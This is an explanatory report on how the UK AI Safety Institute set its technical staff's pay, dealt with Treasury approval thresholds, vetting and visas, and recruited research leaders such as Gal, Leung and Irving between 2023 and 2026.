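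For most civil servants, this would be a serious loss. The Institute for Government estimates that counting pensions cuts private employers' pay lead over the civil service by about half, and the technical staff get that benefit on only about half of their pay. But it also says that a generous pension does little to solve short-term recruitment problems and that some schemes are of little value to high earners. A 26-year-old on a two-year contract who expects to go back to California would probably prefer the cash. Staff who stay longest lose the most, because the missing contributions add up each year, and they are the people the AI Safety Institute has most reason to keep.

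The employer pays no pension contributions on the allowance. The amount can differ by up to £10,000 between two people at the same level, and paying it doesn't change the salary scale for everyone else in the grade. An allowance may also be easier to withdraw than salary. The Home Office's version is non-contractual, so the department isn't obliged to keep paying it. It is unclear from the Institute's adverts whether its own allowance is also non-contractual, but a researcher who moved to an ordinary post elsewhere in government would probably lose it.

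### Who had to approve the pay

The month Hogarth started, HM Treasury issued new rules for high salaries. Its *Guidance for approval of senior pay* (2023) required the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, to approve any central government appointment with total remuneration of £150,000 or more. The total includes base salary, fees and allowances, but not a normal pension. Bonuses have a separate limit of £17,500.

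So all of a Level 7 researcher's £145,000 counts, and it is £5,000 below the threshold. If the Treasury had counted only base salary, the Institute could have paid an allowance of any size without the Chief Secretary's approval. If the Treasury had counted the ordinary pension contribution, the package would have been about £165,000 and every Level 7 offer would have needed approval.

To get that approval, DSIT needed the agreement of its Accounting Officer, Sarah Munby, and of the minister making the appointment. The case then went to the Cabinet Office, the Treasury's permanent secretary and finally the Chief Secretary. Under the guidance, departments were to get approval before advertising and to allow at least three weeks once the Treasury had the form. If a department promised a package without permission, the Chief Secretary could impose a penalty of up to five times its value, or £800,000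 for a £160,000 package.

In exceptional cases, the Chief Secretary could delegate the power to approve a set number of high salaries. One example in the guidance is an organisation that needs to hire several senior people quickly. This resembles the class approval that the Civil Service Commission later gave the Institute for appointments. But the usual conditions of a delegation would have barred salaries above the chief executive's or above £300,000. There is no public sign that the Institute asked for one.

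The current version, HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025), makes secondments easier. When a private company lends someone to government, the Treasury counts only the pay that the public body reimburses. An engineer who earns £250,000 can join without the Chief Secretary's approval if the company pays £150,000 of that. The Civil Service Commission, which also counts the company's share, would still have to agree to the appointment.

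Different controls applied to salaries below £150,000. Departments set their own pay for grades below the senior civil service, within yearly limits set centrally. In 2023 they could raise pay by up to 4.5% on average, with slightly more for the lowest paid. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service pay remit guidance 2024 to 2025* put the limit at 5%, and required Cabinet Office and Treasury ministers to approve anything above it. Ministers would consider proposals for "pay flexibility", meaning a departure from the normal limits, only in "very exceptional circumstances".

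An allowance that doubles a salary is hard to fit into an ordinary pay settlement, so DSIT probably made a business case to both sets of ministers in 2023. No published document confirms this or names the person who approved the technical allowance. The Civil Service Commission's account of how it helped the Institute covers appointments but not pay.

The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service pay remit guidance 2026 to 2027* lowered the limit to 3.5% and left approval of anything higher to Treasury ministers. But the FDA noted that the government had also simplified business cases for recruiting and keeping specialists, a change ministers publicised in the UK government's *Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister rewards the doers not the talkers*.

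### Does the Treasury threshold explain the £145,000 ceiling?

The Institute plausibly set its pay ceiling below the £150,000 threshold to avoid sending routine offers to the Chief Secretary, but no source confirms this. The best evidence is the pay scale itself. Levels 3 to 6 each cover a range of £10,000, with a gap of £10,000 before the next level. On that pattern, Level 7 would run from £145,000 to £155,000 and cross the threshold, but the Institute set it at a single figure instead.

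The original ceiling of £135,000 fits less well, because it was £15,000 below the threshold for the Chief Secretary's approval. The Institute did not need that much room for later pay rises, since the 2023 rules allowed a rise of up to 9% to take an existing employee over the threshold without that approval.

Later events suggest that the approval threshold was not the only thing holding pay down. By November 2025 the Treasury had raised the threshold to £174,000, and only packages above that figure needed approval. The Institute could then have offered Level 7 researchers £29,000 more without going to the Chief Secretary, but ten months later it was still advertising a maximum of £145,000.

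Most likely, the £150,000 threshold influenced the scale when the Institute drew it up, and something else has kept the scale at that level since. That could be the terms of whatever business case ministers approved, the budget, or reluctance to pay researchers more than the people who run the organisation.

The ceiling was not absolute. The AI Security Institute's August advert, *Research Director* (2025), gave a salary range of £105,000 to £145,000. AISI described this as what its senior technical staff generally earned and was willing to consider more for the director. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave £145,000 as the maximum for everyone except senior leaders.

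### Compared with other civil servants and with AI companies

The technical staff are very well paid by civil service standards. According to the Institute for Government, the median civil servant earns £33,980 and the median senior civil servant £88,970. Only 2,915 people, or 0.57% of the civil service, earn more than £100,000, while everyone at Level 5 or above has a package larger than £100,000. DSIT had the highest median salary of any department, at £55,810, which is within £5 of the 2025 base salary for Level 5, so a Level 5 researcher without the allowance would have earned about the department's median.

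The AI Security Institute also pays more than the public body most like it, the Alan Turing Institute, which is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In October 2026 the Turing offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a Distinguished Scientist, AI for Physical Systems. A few months earlier it had advertised a two-year post at £45,505 to £51,465 that required eligibility for the highest common level of security vetting. The lowest technical salary at the AI Security Institute is £65,000, so moving to the government could mean a large rise for a young researcher in a British university or institute.

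For someone at a leading AI company, the salary meant a pay cut. Firm figures from 2023 are scarce, partly because OpenAI and Google DeepMind described the pay in their adverts only as "competitive". The Stack cited a New York Times report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million, but that report dated from 2018, and pay for the most sought-after researchers is a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer could get. Hogarth estimated to the Lords that his candidates could earn ten times as much in the private sector, which is roughly right for people at the top of the market.

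The pay gap had not closed by 2026. The New York Times reported that many of the Institute's staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages to work for at most about $195,000. The comparison is rough because much of a company package usually comes as shares, which could end up worth far more or far less.

Government work has some financial value beyond the salary. Ellie O'Shea, a consultant at the recruitment firm Trident Search, told The Stack that people who pass security vetting can command higher pay on later projects. That probably matters more to a cybersecurity contractor than to a machine learning researcher, who could already choose between employers. The Institute relied mainly on appeals to mission.

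### Cost and fairness

The government could never have matched the companies' pay. At the exchange rate the New York Times used, paying 100 researchers $2 million each would cost about £149 million a year, more than the Taskforce's entire start-up funding. The allowance costs far less. By June 2026 the Institute had more than 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*. If 100 of them each drew £48,380, the middle of the Level 5 range, the allowances would come to about £4.8 million a year, a modest sum for a body backed by £360 million of government money. Without the allowance, the Institute would have had to offer £55,805 to people who could earn several times that elsewhere, and it would have had too few of them to do its testing.

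The allowance also makes administrative sense. The Institute for Government suspects that departments promote some officials mainly to raise their pay, even when the job doesn't require the higher grade. With an allowance, the AI Safety Institute can pay an engineer as much as a director without giving them a director's grade.

Fairness is the harder problem, especially inside the Institute. In March 2026 the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* offered £81,000 to £117,800 to run recruitment, staff management, finance and security, and sit on the executive committee. A Level 6 researcher's package starts at £125,000. That August, the AI Security Institute's *Head of Finance and Business Services AISI* offered £69,675 to £82,860, less than a Level 4 researcher gets.

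Even the Institute's director can receive less than a Level 7 researcher on the new scale. The Institute advertised the director's job in June 2026 at £100,000 to £162,500. At the bottom of that range, salary and employer pension contribution together come to about £129,000, compared with £166,600 for the researcher. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026) describes a maximum salary similar to the director's for another senior Whitehall post, that of the official promoting the use of AI across departments.

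Other civil servants have reason to resent the technical allowance. Median pay in each grade has fallen by between 11% and 22% in real terms since 2010, and in 2022 only 28% of officials felt that their pay reflected their performance. A policy official who advises ministers on the same models gets no allowance. Cutting researchers' pay would not raise anyone else's, though, and companies do not compete for policy officials in the same way. The allowance is defensible where the Institute would otherwise fail to hire, but harder to defend for work that ordinary government technologists could do. The adverts do not distinguish between a specialist in model training and a software engineer at the same level.

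### Still working on pay in 2026

Three years after the first adverts, AISI advertised for a pay and reward lead to help solve what it called "complex and novel problems around pay, retention, and workforce competitiveness". The work was a top priority for the director and the chief technology officer.

The new recruit would take on projects about the technical allowance and retention, help to develop "non-standard reward approaches", and coordinate the evidence for individual senior pay cases. One measure of success was greater "clarity and momentum" on senior pay and the allowance, which suggests that neither was settled. It is unclear from the advert what had gone wrong, or whether staff were leaving over money, but the Institute evidently did not think a fixed scale ending at £145,000 was enough.

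Pay was also an issue in senior recruitment. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was inviting expressions of interest in a research director post, 14 months after it had advertised for a research director and promised flexibility on salary. It may have filled the first vacancy and wanted another director, and pay may not have been a reason for the new search. The pay and reward lead, whose job would include cases like this, would earn £44,620 a year, less than a third of a Level 7 researcher's package.

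## Finding, persuading and testing candidates

Hogarth could not match company pay, so he had to find researchers who would come for other reasons, and there were few to choose from. Michelle Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2023 that, by some accounts, the people who truly understood frontier AI would fit "into one train carriage". That is a fair picture of the researchers, though the Taskforce also needed software engineers, who are far more numerous. Most of the researchers already had good jobs and were not reading government job adverts.

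### Where the candidates came from

Hogarth appealed for applicants in his September 2023 report and linked to an application page. He asked for researchers interested in technical risk assessments of frontier models, and said he planned to grow the team by another order of magnitude. "We need more Nitarshans!" he wrote, after describing what the department's one frontier researcher had achieved.

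The second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce, published at the end of October, linked to an expression-of-interest form that the team hosted on Google Forms instead of a government site. Such a form lets researchers put their names down without applying for a particular post, and recruiters can return to the list when a suitable job comes up. The Institute was still collecting expressions of interest from technical staff three years later.

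The same October report linked to two adverts on LinkedIn, and Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quoted from both. The senior research engineer had to know how to train, fine-tune or evaluate current models, or how to do "scaffolding", writing the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps. The Taskforce also wanted applicants for this post to "care deeply about the societal impacts and long-term implications of their work". The senior software engineer would build tools for the researchers when the Taskforce could not buy suitable ones.

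Recruitment then became more conventional. In January 2024 Wired-Gov, a site that carries government announcements, listed several Institute vacancies, with applications through Civil Service Jobs, the government's recruitment site. One was for someone to lead tests of whether models could copy or improve themselves without human control. From May the Institute also advertised on its own website.

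Much of the persuading happened in private. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area that autumn, Hogarth wrote that AI researchers he hadn't known about were telling their networks to join, while others were using up their goodwill with company leaders to argue for the Taskforce's work. Readers of online AI safety forums reposted the September report and later shared a list of more than 20 vacancies. In a field this small, a trusted colleague's recommendation probably mattered more than an advert, though nobody has published a breakdown of where applicants came from.

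Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who co-founded the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, agreed to join the Taskforce on secondment to develop tests of how models affect society. In spring 2024 the Institute signed agreements with its American and Canadian counterparts that allowed staff exchanges.

In September 2023 Hogarth named five places where members of the Frontier AI Taskforce had worked. Two were technology companies, Microsoft and DeepMind. The other three were American AI safety organisations: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Redwood and the Center for AI Safety were also partners of the Taskforce. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. Hogarth did not say how many people came from each organisation, and "experience from" DeepMind could mean anything from an internship to years on the staff. Still, the list suggests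 that his early recruiting was most successful among people already worried about AI.

### "We can compete on mission"

Hogarth wrote in October that persuading leading researchers to join the government was the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced. The top companies offered higher pay, prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. His answer was, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The mission was to build, in the public interest, the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

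Early candidates also wanted to know who else was coming. In July 2023, one potential recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Geoffrey Irving, a well-known safety researcher at Google DeepMind. After Irving agreed to join, Hogarth named him and the other research leaders when appealing for more applicants.

Irving's *Why I joined AISI*, which the Institute published in October 2024, is the fullest account of why the offer worked. He thought AI safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks well enough to help companies coordinate. He expected to have more influence working close to policy, where technical people were scarcer than in company safety teams. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the Institute was the better choice.

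Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety work inside an AI company can speed up AI development as well as make AI safer. He believed the benefits often outweighed the harm, but found that argument "uneasy to live in day to day". A government team that built no models could relieve that unease, and a company could not do so by raising salaries.

Some of the staff who turned down company packages described their time in government to The New York Times as a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, joined the Institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Because the contracts are fixed-term, a researcher who believes that the next few years matter most can spend two of them in government without giving up a career in industry.

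This evidence comes from people who accepted offers, and Irving was writing to attract applicants. No one has published how many researchers declined or why. Recruiting on mission also appeals most to people who already think that advanced AI is dangerous. That belief is useful motivation for finding faults in a model, but a team that shares it may be slow to notice when a risk is smaller than expected.

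### What the recruits had to take on trust

Researchers also joined for the chance to work on models that nobody outside the companies had seen. In September 2023 Hogarth wrote that the leading companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access". Seven weeks later the Taskforce was still working with them to secure that access. In December, Donelan told MPs that the team had evaluated some existing models but not the next generation, which wasn't ready for testing. In February 2024 Hogarth announced the first tests of models before their release, so someone who joined in August may have waited up to six months for the most distinctive part of the job.

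Access to models remained patchy. On 20 May 2024 Hogarth wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies on testing before release. Eight days later the Commons science committee praised the Institute's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that it could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. Both accounts could be accurate if some companies were cooperating and others were not. That November, Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the Institute on testing their most advanced models.

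By 2026 the Institute had much more to offer candidates. That April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, and the Institute was the only government body outside the United States that received access for safety testing. The companies still did not tell the Institute's researchers how they had trained their best models.

The second attraction was computing power. Hogarth said in September 2023 that he wanted government researchers to have the same resources for safety work as they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. In the short term they relied on the Downing Street data science team. More computing power was due to come from Isambard-AI, a planned supercomputer in Bristol with thousands of specialised chips. Hogarth wrote in October that such investments "fundamentally change the kind of projects researchers can take on", but the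 machine did not yet exist, and in December Donelan expected it to come into use the following summer. The first recruits therefore could not count on it for large experiments on the inner workings of models, one of the Taskforce's main reasons for wanting more computing power.

Ministers kept their promise of influence before their other promises to recruits, giving researchers a couple of months into a new job an audience that few get so early. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, the team gave ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

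Candidates who read the October report closely could see that neither the model access nor the supercomputer was available yet. Those who had signed up after the September report had more reason to feel misled, because they could easily have read "already committed" to mean that the models were ready to test.

### Tests and interviews

No public source describes how the Taskforce chose its first recruits in 2023. The stages below come from AISI's careers page as of November 2026, and the earlier process may have been shorter or less formal.

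An applicant for a technical post sends a CV and a short written statement. One or two skills assessments follow, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and then two to four interviews, including a conversation with the Institute's leadership. The Institute adjusts the assessments and interviews to the role and the candidate. For appointments under its class approval, the Institute also had to hold behavioural interviews, which cover how someone works, such as how they have handled a disagreement or a failing project.

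Many ordinary civil service interviews rely mainly on behavioural questions, which ask for examples of past conduct. A panel scores the answers against set criteria. Candidates learn to answer in the "STAR" format, describing a situation, the task they faced, the action they took and the result. This works reasonably well for hiring a general manager, because someone who has run one difficult project can probably run another. It is a poor way to find out whether an engineer can fine-tune a model, because a fluent candidate can describe a project on which a colleague did the hard part. The same candidate will struggle to fake ability in a coding test.

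AISI has also loosened the interview format for non-technical roles. Interviews still follow civil service requirements, but applicants do not have to use STAR answers. The Institute advises them to prepare to talk about their careers and how they would approach the problems in the job.

The conversation with leadership probably serves a different purpose from the tests. AISI wants people who see what needs doing without waiting for instructions, and who drop work that has no effect on decisions. Both qualities are hard to judge from code. Senior candidates could also ask questions. While he was still deciding whether to join, Irving asked what he would work on if other people were already covering evaluations. Someone replied, "What do you think?" Irving went to the whiteboard, listed many topics and concluded that there was plenty to do. The exchange tested his judgement as a researcher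 and helped to persuade him.

### Should assessors know who the candidate is?

Many public employers remove names from applications before the first sift, so that assessors cannot discriminate by sex or ethnic background. They also use standard panels that ask everyone the same questions. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at the Institute, thinks both practices, though well meant, can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills.

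Sifting applications without names works poorly in machine learning, because the best evidence of what a researcher can do is often their published papers and code, which carry their name. Without these, an assessor has to rely mostly on the candidate's own description of their work. Removing names also makes little sense when the recruiter has approached the candidate personally, as must have happened often in 2023. On standard panels, members who are not specialists may not be able to tell whether a confident answer is a good one, and fixed questions leave them little room to follow up on unusual work.

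These safeguards matter most when hiring relies on personal networks. A recruiter who finds people through friends in San Francisco and a few well-known safety organisations will tend to keep hiring from the same circle. A capable engineer outside that circle has a better chance if the assessor sees only the work. In such a small field, the interviewers may also know the candidates or have written papers with them. Set questions and written scores at least leave a record that someone else can check, which matters more when there has been no open competition.

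Whether to assess candidates anonymously should probably depend on the job. For a research scientist, reading the person's papers is worth the loss of anonymity. The case for giving up anonymity is much weaker for a software engineer, because there are far more qualified people and an assessor can mark a coding test without knowing who wrote it. The Institute's public description of its process does not make clear whether it makes this distinction.

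Complaints about hiring methods extended beyond the Institute. Computer Weekly's *Government needs to fix tech staff hiring process, says Whitehall's AI boss* covers evidence given to MPs on plans for a new digital centre of government, including concern about a shortage of real technical experts.

### Nationality and security vetting

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and can sponsor their visas. This helps it recruit researchers, who were the hardest people to find. Applicants for other posts must meet the usual civil service nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain in Britain or settled status as an EU citizen.

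Vetting is a bigger obstacle for foreigners. Not every job requires it, and each advert states the level required. The two lower levels, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, for people who need regular access to the most secret material, usually requires at least ten years.

An American engineer who moved from San Francisco to London on a two-year contract could start work on a visa if her post needed no clearance. But she would not normally meet the residence requirement for even the lower levels of clearance until her contract was about to end. If she then went home, the government would never have been able to show her its secret intelligence on the threats she was testing for.

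This weakens the case for testing models inside government, which rested partly on the government's secret knowledge. Wallich also pointed out that slow and restrictive clearance can stop experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing their own knowledge in classified settings. The Institute can partly get round the problem because it also recruits from the British intelligence agencies. Cleared staff can presumably handle the secret material while their colleagues build the tests and tools, but the two groups cannot discuss everything they know.

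### How long hiring took

The Institute told the Civil Service Commission that its candidates were used to starting a job a week after applying. It was asking for looser rules at the time, and no published evidence supports the figure. It may have been true of some start-ups, but large companies generally hold several rounds of interviews, and many employees have to work a notice period before they can move. The Institute's own three to six assessments would be hard to fit into a week even if nobody needed vetting or a visa.

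The team has published no figure for its own time to hire, but a few dates give a rough idea. On 12 September 2023, three months into his term as chair, Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee that he had ten people with real frontier expertise. Most of them had probably gone from first contact to agreed post within those three months, which is quick for any large organisation. Senior people took longer. Hogarth announced Irving's appointment on 5 February 2024, and Irving started in April, at least eight weeks later, not counting the time he took to decide.

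Before people could start, the department also had to check whether their investments or other work conflicted with the job. Almost anyone with the right experience was likely to have a connection to an AI company. Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, told MPs in December 2023 that her department had set up a dedicated team to run these checks for the Taskforce so that it could "bring people on quickly". The checks varied with each person's role and exposure to policy. When Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour member of the committee, said MPs would have to take the department's word for it, Munby replied that this was how the process usually worked.

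Hogarth had promised in September to hire "at start-up speed". In the fourth progress report he mentioned "the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" but gave no examples. Without a record of how long each stage took, it is impossible to tell whether interviews, vetting or approvals for appointments and pay caused the main delay.

### The San Francisco office

On 20 May 2024 the Institute announced that it would open an office in San Francisco. The first purpose given in the AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* was to "hire more top talent". The others were to work closely with the American AI Safety Institute and to see more of the wider research community. The office was due to open that summer, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Hogarth wrote in the fourth report that readers would "soon be able to work for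 the UK AI Safety Institute in Silicon Valley" and job adverts would follow.

The plan made sense for recruiting. Many of the people Hogarth wanted lived in or near the city, and some who liked the mission would not have moved their families to London for a two-year contract. Americans working there would not have needed British visas. But the office would not have made the pay more competitive, and its staff would have worked close to the companies competing to hire them. Years spent in California also would not have counted towards the residence requirement for vetting.

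There is no public evidence that the office opened. Ilott and Leung did not mention it in their review of the Institute's first year, published that November. In a list of the AI Security Institute's posts up to December 2025, it appears only in the two announcements from May 2024. By November 2026 the careers page offered jobs in London, with the option of working from government offices in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford or Bristol.

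The government doesn't seem to have announced a cancellation either. A few staff may have worked in San Francisco without a formal office, but the plan most likely lapsed. Labour won the general election less than two months after the government announced the office, and the new ministers may have had little interest in paying for a foreign office their predecessors had promised.

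## Recruiting research leaders from universities and AI companies

Hogarth was an investor and Ilott a civil servant, so they had to recruit people who could decide what the new researchers should test. Hogarth announced six of these research leaders between September 2023 and February 2024. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving left jobs at AI companies to join. Yarin Gal, David Krueger and Chris Summerfield kept their university posts, and Rumman Chowdhury kept hers at a non-profit she had co-founded.

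### Borrowing academics

The Frontier AI Taskforce recruited Gal first, announcing on 7 September 2023 that he would be its research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, where he runs a machine learning group called OATML. Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who studies deep learning and alignment, had a smaller role. He was to work with the Taskforce before the summit while it decided what to research.

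Gal's arrangement was a dual appointment, in which one person divides the week between a university post and a government post. It suited the autumn of 2023 because it was quick, and the summit was only eight weeks away. A professor who stays at the university can start as soon as it and the department agree terms, without having to work a notice period or find new supervisors for doctoral students.

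Working part-time also let Gal keep his university post. When he agreed to join, the Taskforce was a few months old and had no promise of a long-term future. Sunak did not announce a longer-lasting institute until 26 October. Giving up a permanent university post to join would have been a risk, so it was reasonable to ask an established scientist for only part of the week.

In return, the Taskforce got a scientist whose work other researchers already knew. It had little research of its own yet, so candidates had to judge the likely quality of its science by the people leading it.

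Gal's other work limited the time he could give the Taskforce. If he had worked there two days a week from the September announcement, for example, he would have had about 16 working days before the summit. The published announcements don't say how he actually split his week. Christ Church, his Oxford college, describes him as its tutor in computer science, a group leader in the university's computer science department and a research director at the Institute. In March 2026 he and two colleagues also began a project on making language models safer against attack, according to the University of Oxford.

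Some of this work overlaps, which reduces the downside. Christ Church reported on a study that Gal worked on with Stephen Casper, then at the Institute. The study found that if developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, a model has little to build on when someone later tries to teach it the dangerous skill. That finding would be useful to a government worried about freely downloadable models, regardless of who employed the researchers.

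Xander Davies, who founded the Institute's team for attacking model safeguards, began a doctorate in Gal's group in 2024, with Gal as one of his two supervisors, according to OATML's *Xander Davies*. This lets the Institute keep a talented young researcher who might otherwise have left to do a PhD. But it also gives Gal, a senior figure at the Institute, a say in Davies's degree, which could be awkward if they disagreed about a test result.

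Gal has stayed longer than the two years normally allowed for someone hired by exception. The AI Security Institute's *Yarin Gal* page still listed him as research director in May 2026, two years and eight months after the announcement. The Commission may have agreed to a longer term, or the Institute may have paid Oxford for part of his time. In that second case, he might never have been a civil servant.

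Krueger stayed for a much shorter time. In February 2024 Hogarth thanked him for "a brilliant six months" and wrote that he was returning to academia and to advocacy on AI safety. He had therefore probably started in early August, about a month before the Taskforce named him. The Taskforce got help with its research plan when it most needed it, and did not have to find him a permanent job afterwards.

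Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined as research director for societal impacts. His college, Wadham, published the news on 23 January 2024 in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024), and Hogarth announced it on 5 February. Summerfield too kept his university work. The University of Oxford's *Christopher Summerfield* describes a research group that studies how people learn and make decisions, and lists a major grant from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity.

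Summerfield's background in neuroscience suited the societal impacts team, which was to study how talking to AI systems affects people and what people use them for. Testing whether a chatbot can change someone's mind requires experiments on people, which few machine learning engineers are trained to run. Summerfield had also worked in industry, as a research scientist at DeepMind until 2023 alongside his academic career, so the university and company recruits were less distinct than their job titles suggest.

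### Leaving an AI company

The Frontier AI Taskforce announced Leung's arrival from OpenAI in its second report on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. At OpenAI she had led work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. Her work covered regulation, international agreements and safety protocols for the company's future models.

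Leung's background was more in policy research than in engineering. She wrote her Oxford doctorate on AI governance and, according to GovAI's page *Jade Leung*, helped to found and lead that research group before she went to OpenAI. The page also lists a paper of hers on testing models for extreme risks, so she had thought about the Institute's central task before the Institute existed.

The October report gave no job title for her, but by 20 May 2024 she was chief technology officer, according to the AI Security Institute. In a September 2024 TIME profile, Billy Perrigo described her main task as turning the Institute into a body capable of advanced safety research. She was hiring its staff and overseeing the design of tests for whether models could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. That job requires knowing what the government needs to find out and who could find it out,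 which may matter more than writing code.

In Perrigo's words, Leung took "a big pay cut" when she left OpenAI, but he gave no figure for either salary. Leung explained that she wanted a body representing the public to make decisions on governing AI, and argued that these decisions had to be made outside the companies building the models. Perrigo also wrote that she quit in October 2023 to become chief technology officer, but she didn't publicly get that title until about seven months after she joined, though she may have been promised it privately.

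Irving was the most prominent of the six. In July 2023, a potential recruit had thought the Taskforce might never attract him. He had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and before that co-led a Google Brain team that trained neural networks to prove theorems. His best-known idea is debate, a way of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two systems argue against each other and a person judges, on the theory that a flaw is easier to spot once an opponent has pointed it out.

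Accounts of Irving's move give different dates. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) described him in February as still working for the company. Irving's own account, in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), is probably more reliable. He wrote that he left in December 2023 and officially started at the Institute in April 2024, so he had made up his mind within about five months of the July conversation. Between the two jobs he travelled with his family, wandered around London and worked on a mathematical project, so government procedure does not explain the whole four-month gap.

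Irving cited the slow progress of safety research and his unease about working inside a company as reasons for moving. He blamed competition more than the people. He thought most of them meant well, but that the market kept pushing them to choose speed over caution. In TIME's 2024 profile *Geoffrey Irving*, he said that even companies that want to put safety first "are not in a position where that's easy to do". He did not mention pay in either of his essays about the Institute.

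When Irving left DeepMind, he assumed that he was putting technical research aside to advise policymakers, because he thought the safety work he cared about needed a company's models and computing power. He later called this "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*. Some experiments do need to happen inside a company, such as those that require full access to the newest models. But he thought that company researchers had come to see such experiments as the important part of the work, partly through groupthink, and had neglected other approaches.

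His own job supports this. He began by spending about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, he was spending about 80% of it advising research teams across the Institute, and he had become its chief scientist. He also quickly gained the policy influence he had hoped for. Within days of starting, he was checking the technical wording of the promises AI companies were to make at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

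If Irving believed that serious safety research happens only in companies, many of the colleagues the government hoped to recruit probably did too. He joined the Institute anyway because he wanted to do a different kind of work. A researcher who wanted to keep doing experiments would have needed convincing that the Institute could support experimental research, and in early 2024 it had little evidence to offer.

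Leung and Irving knew from working at AI companies how the developers operated, which no professor could have learned from published papers. But the Institute was going to test their former employers' models. DSIT's conflict of interest rules covered every appointment, but none of Hogarth's four progress reports mentions whether either of them stood aside from those tests. They may not have needed to, since many other people worked on each test.

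Full-time recruits did not always stay full time. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made Leung his AI adviser. She kept her post at the Institute and divided her time between the two roles, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. The Institute had to share her with Downing Street, as it had to share Gal, another senior recruit, with a university.

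### The case of Rumman Chowdhury

Adding Chowdhury should have broadened the team. She had led Twitter's group on ethics and accountability in machine learning and organised a large public exercise at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, where visitors tried to make AI models misbehave. Only weeks before, Baroness Harding had complained to Hogarth that his advisory board had no ethicist.

The summary in the October 2023 report listed Chowdhury with Leung as people the Taskforce had "recruited", and said she was joining "from Humane Intelligence", the non-profit she had co-founded. A longer description in the same report called her the non-profit's current chief executive and said only that she would be "working with the Taskforce" on safety infrastructure and on evaluating the effects of AI on society. The summary implied that she had joined the staff, as Leung had, but the longer description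 sounds more like a part-time role or consultancy.

On 5 February 2024, Hogarth wrote that "we announced" Chowdhury as a research director in October. The October report did not use that title, but another announcement may have. Hogarth said she and the Institute had agreed to find other ways of working together, partly so she could concentrate on her other projects, and thanked her for "support and advice". The industry group techUK called her departure a "notable loss" in its *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024).

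Hogarth's wording is consistent with several explanations. Chowdhury may have started as a research director and found that she could not do two jobs, agreed to take the post but never properly begun, or been an adviser all along, with a title that overstated her role. The last two are somewhat more likely because Hogarth thanked her for her advice, but his use of "partly" could also reflect a disagreement that neither side wanted to make public.

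Chowdhury doesn't appear to have given her own account. In an interview with Dasgupta (2026), *‘World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety’*, she argued that the tools for testing AI are scientifically inadequate and that companies' and governments' commitments don't survive changes of leadership. That criticism is about the field in general and gives little basis for explaining what happened in London.

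Krueger's title raises a smaller version of the same problem. Hogarth's September and February reports don't call him a research director, but Krueger uses the title himself, and so does CIFAR's profile *David Krueger*. CIFAR is a Canadian research organisation that helps to fund him. He probably held the title inside the Taskforce, and Hogarth just didn't mention it. Krueger's later career supports Hogarth's explanation for his leaving, since in 2025 he founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

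These cases suggest that the government's announcements of senior hires are good evidence that someone had agreed to be involved, but poor evidence of how much that person was doing. In September the government announced that Gal "will join", and in February that Irving "is joining", although he would not start until April. None of the announcements includes working hours or the length of a contract. Later signs that the person was at work, such as a paper or a job advert for their team, are better evidence than the announcement.

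According to the same February report, Summerfield was in charge of societal impacts, which included much of the work Chowdhury had come to do. The Institute kept working on the subject, but it replaced someone known for ethics and public testing with an experimental scientist, which did little to answer Harding's complaint.

### Did the senior names bring in others?

Hogarth clearly thought that research leaders would attract other applicants. In February 2024 he invited researchers who would "love to work with" Summerfield, Irving, Leung and Gal to apply, and listed vacancies, including one for a head of engineering. The AI Security Institute was still naming research leaders to applicants in early 2026, when its advert for the team that attacks model safeguards said that Davies and Eric Winsor led the team and that Irving and Gal advised it.

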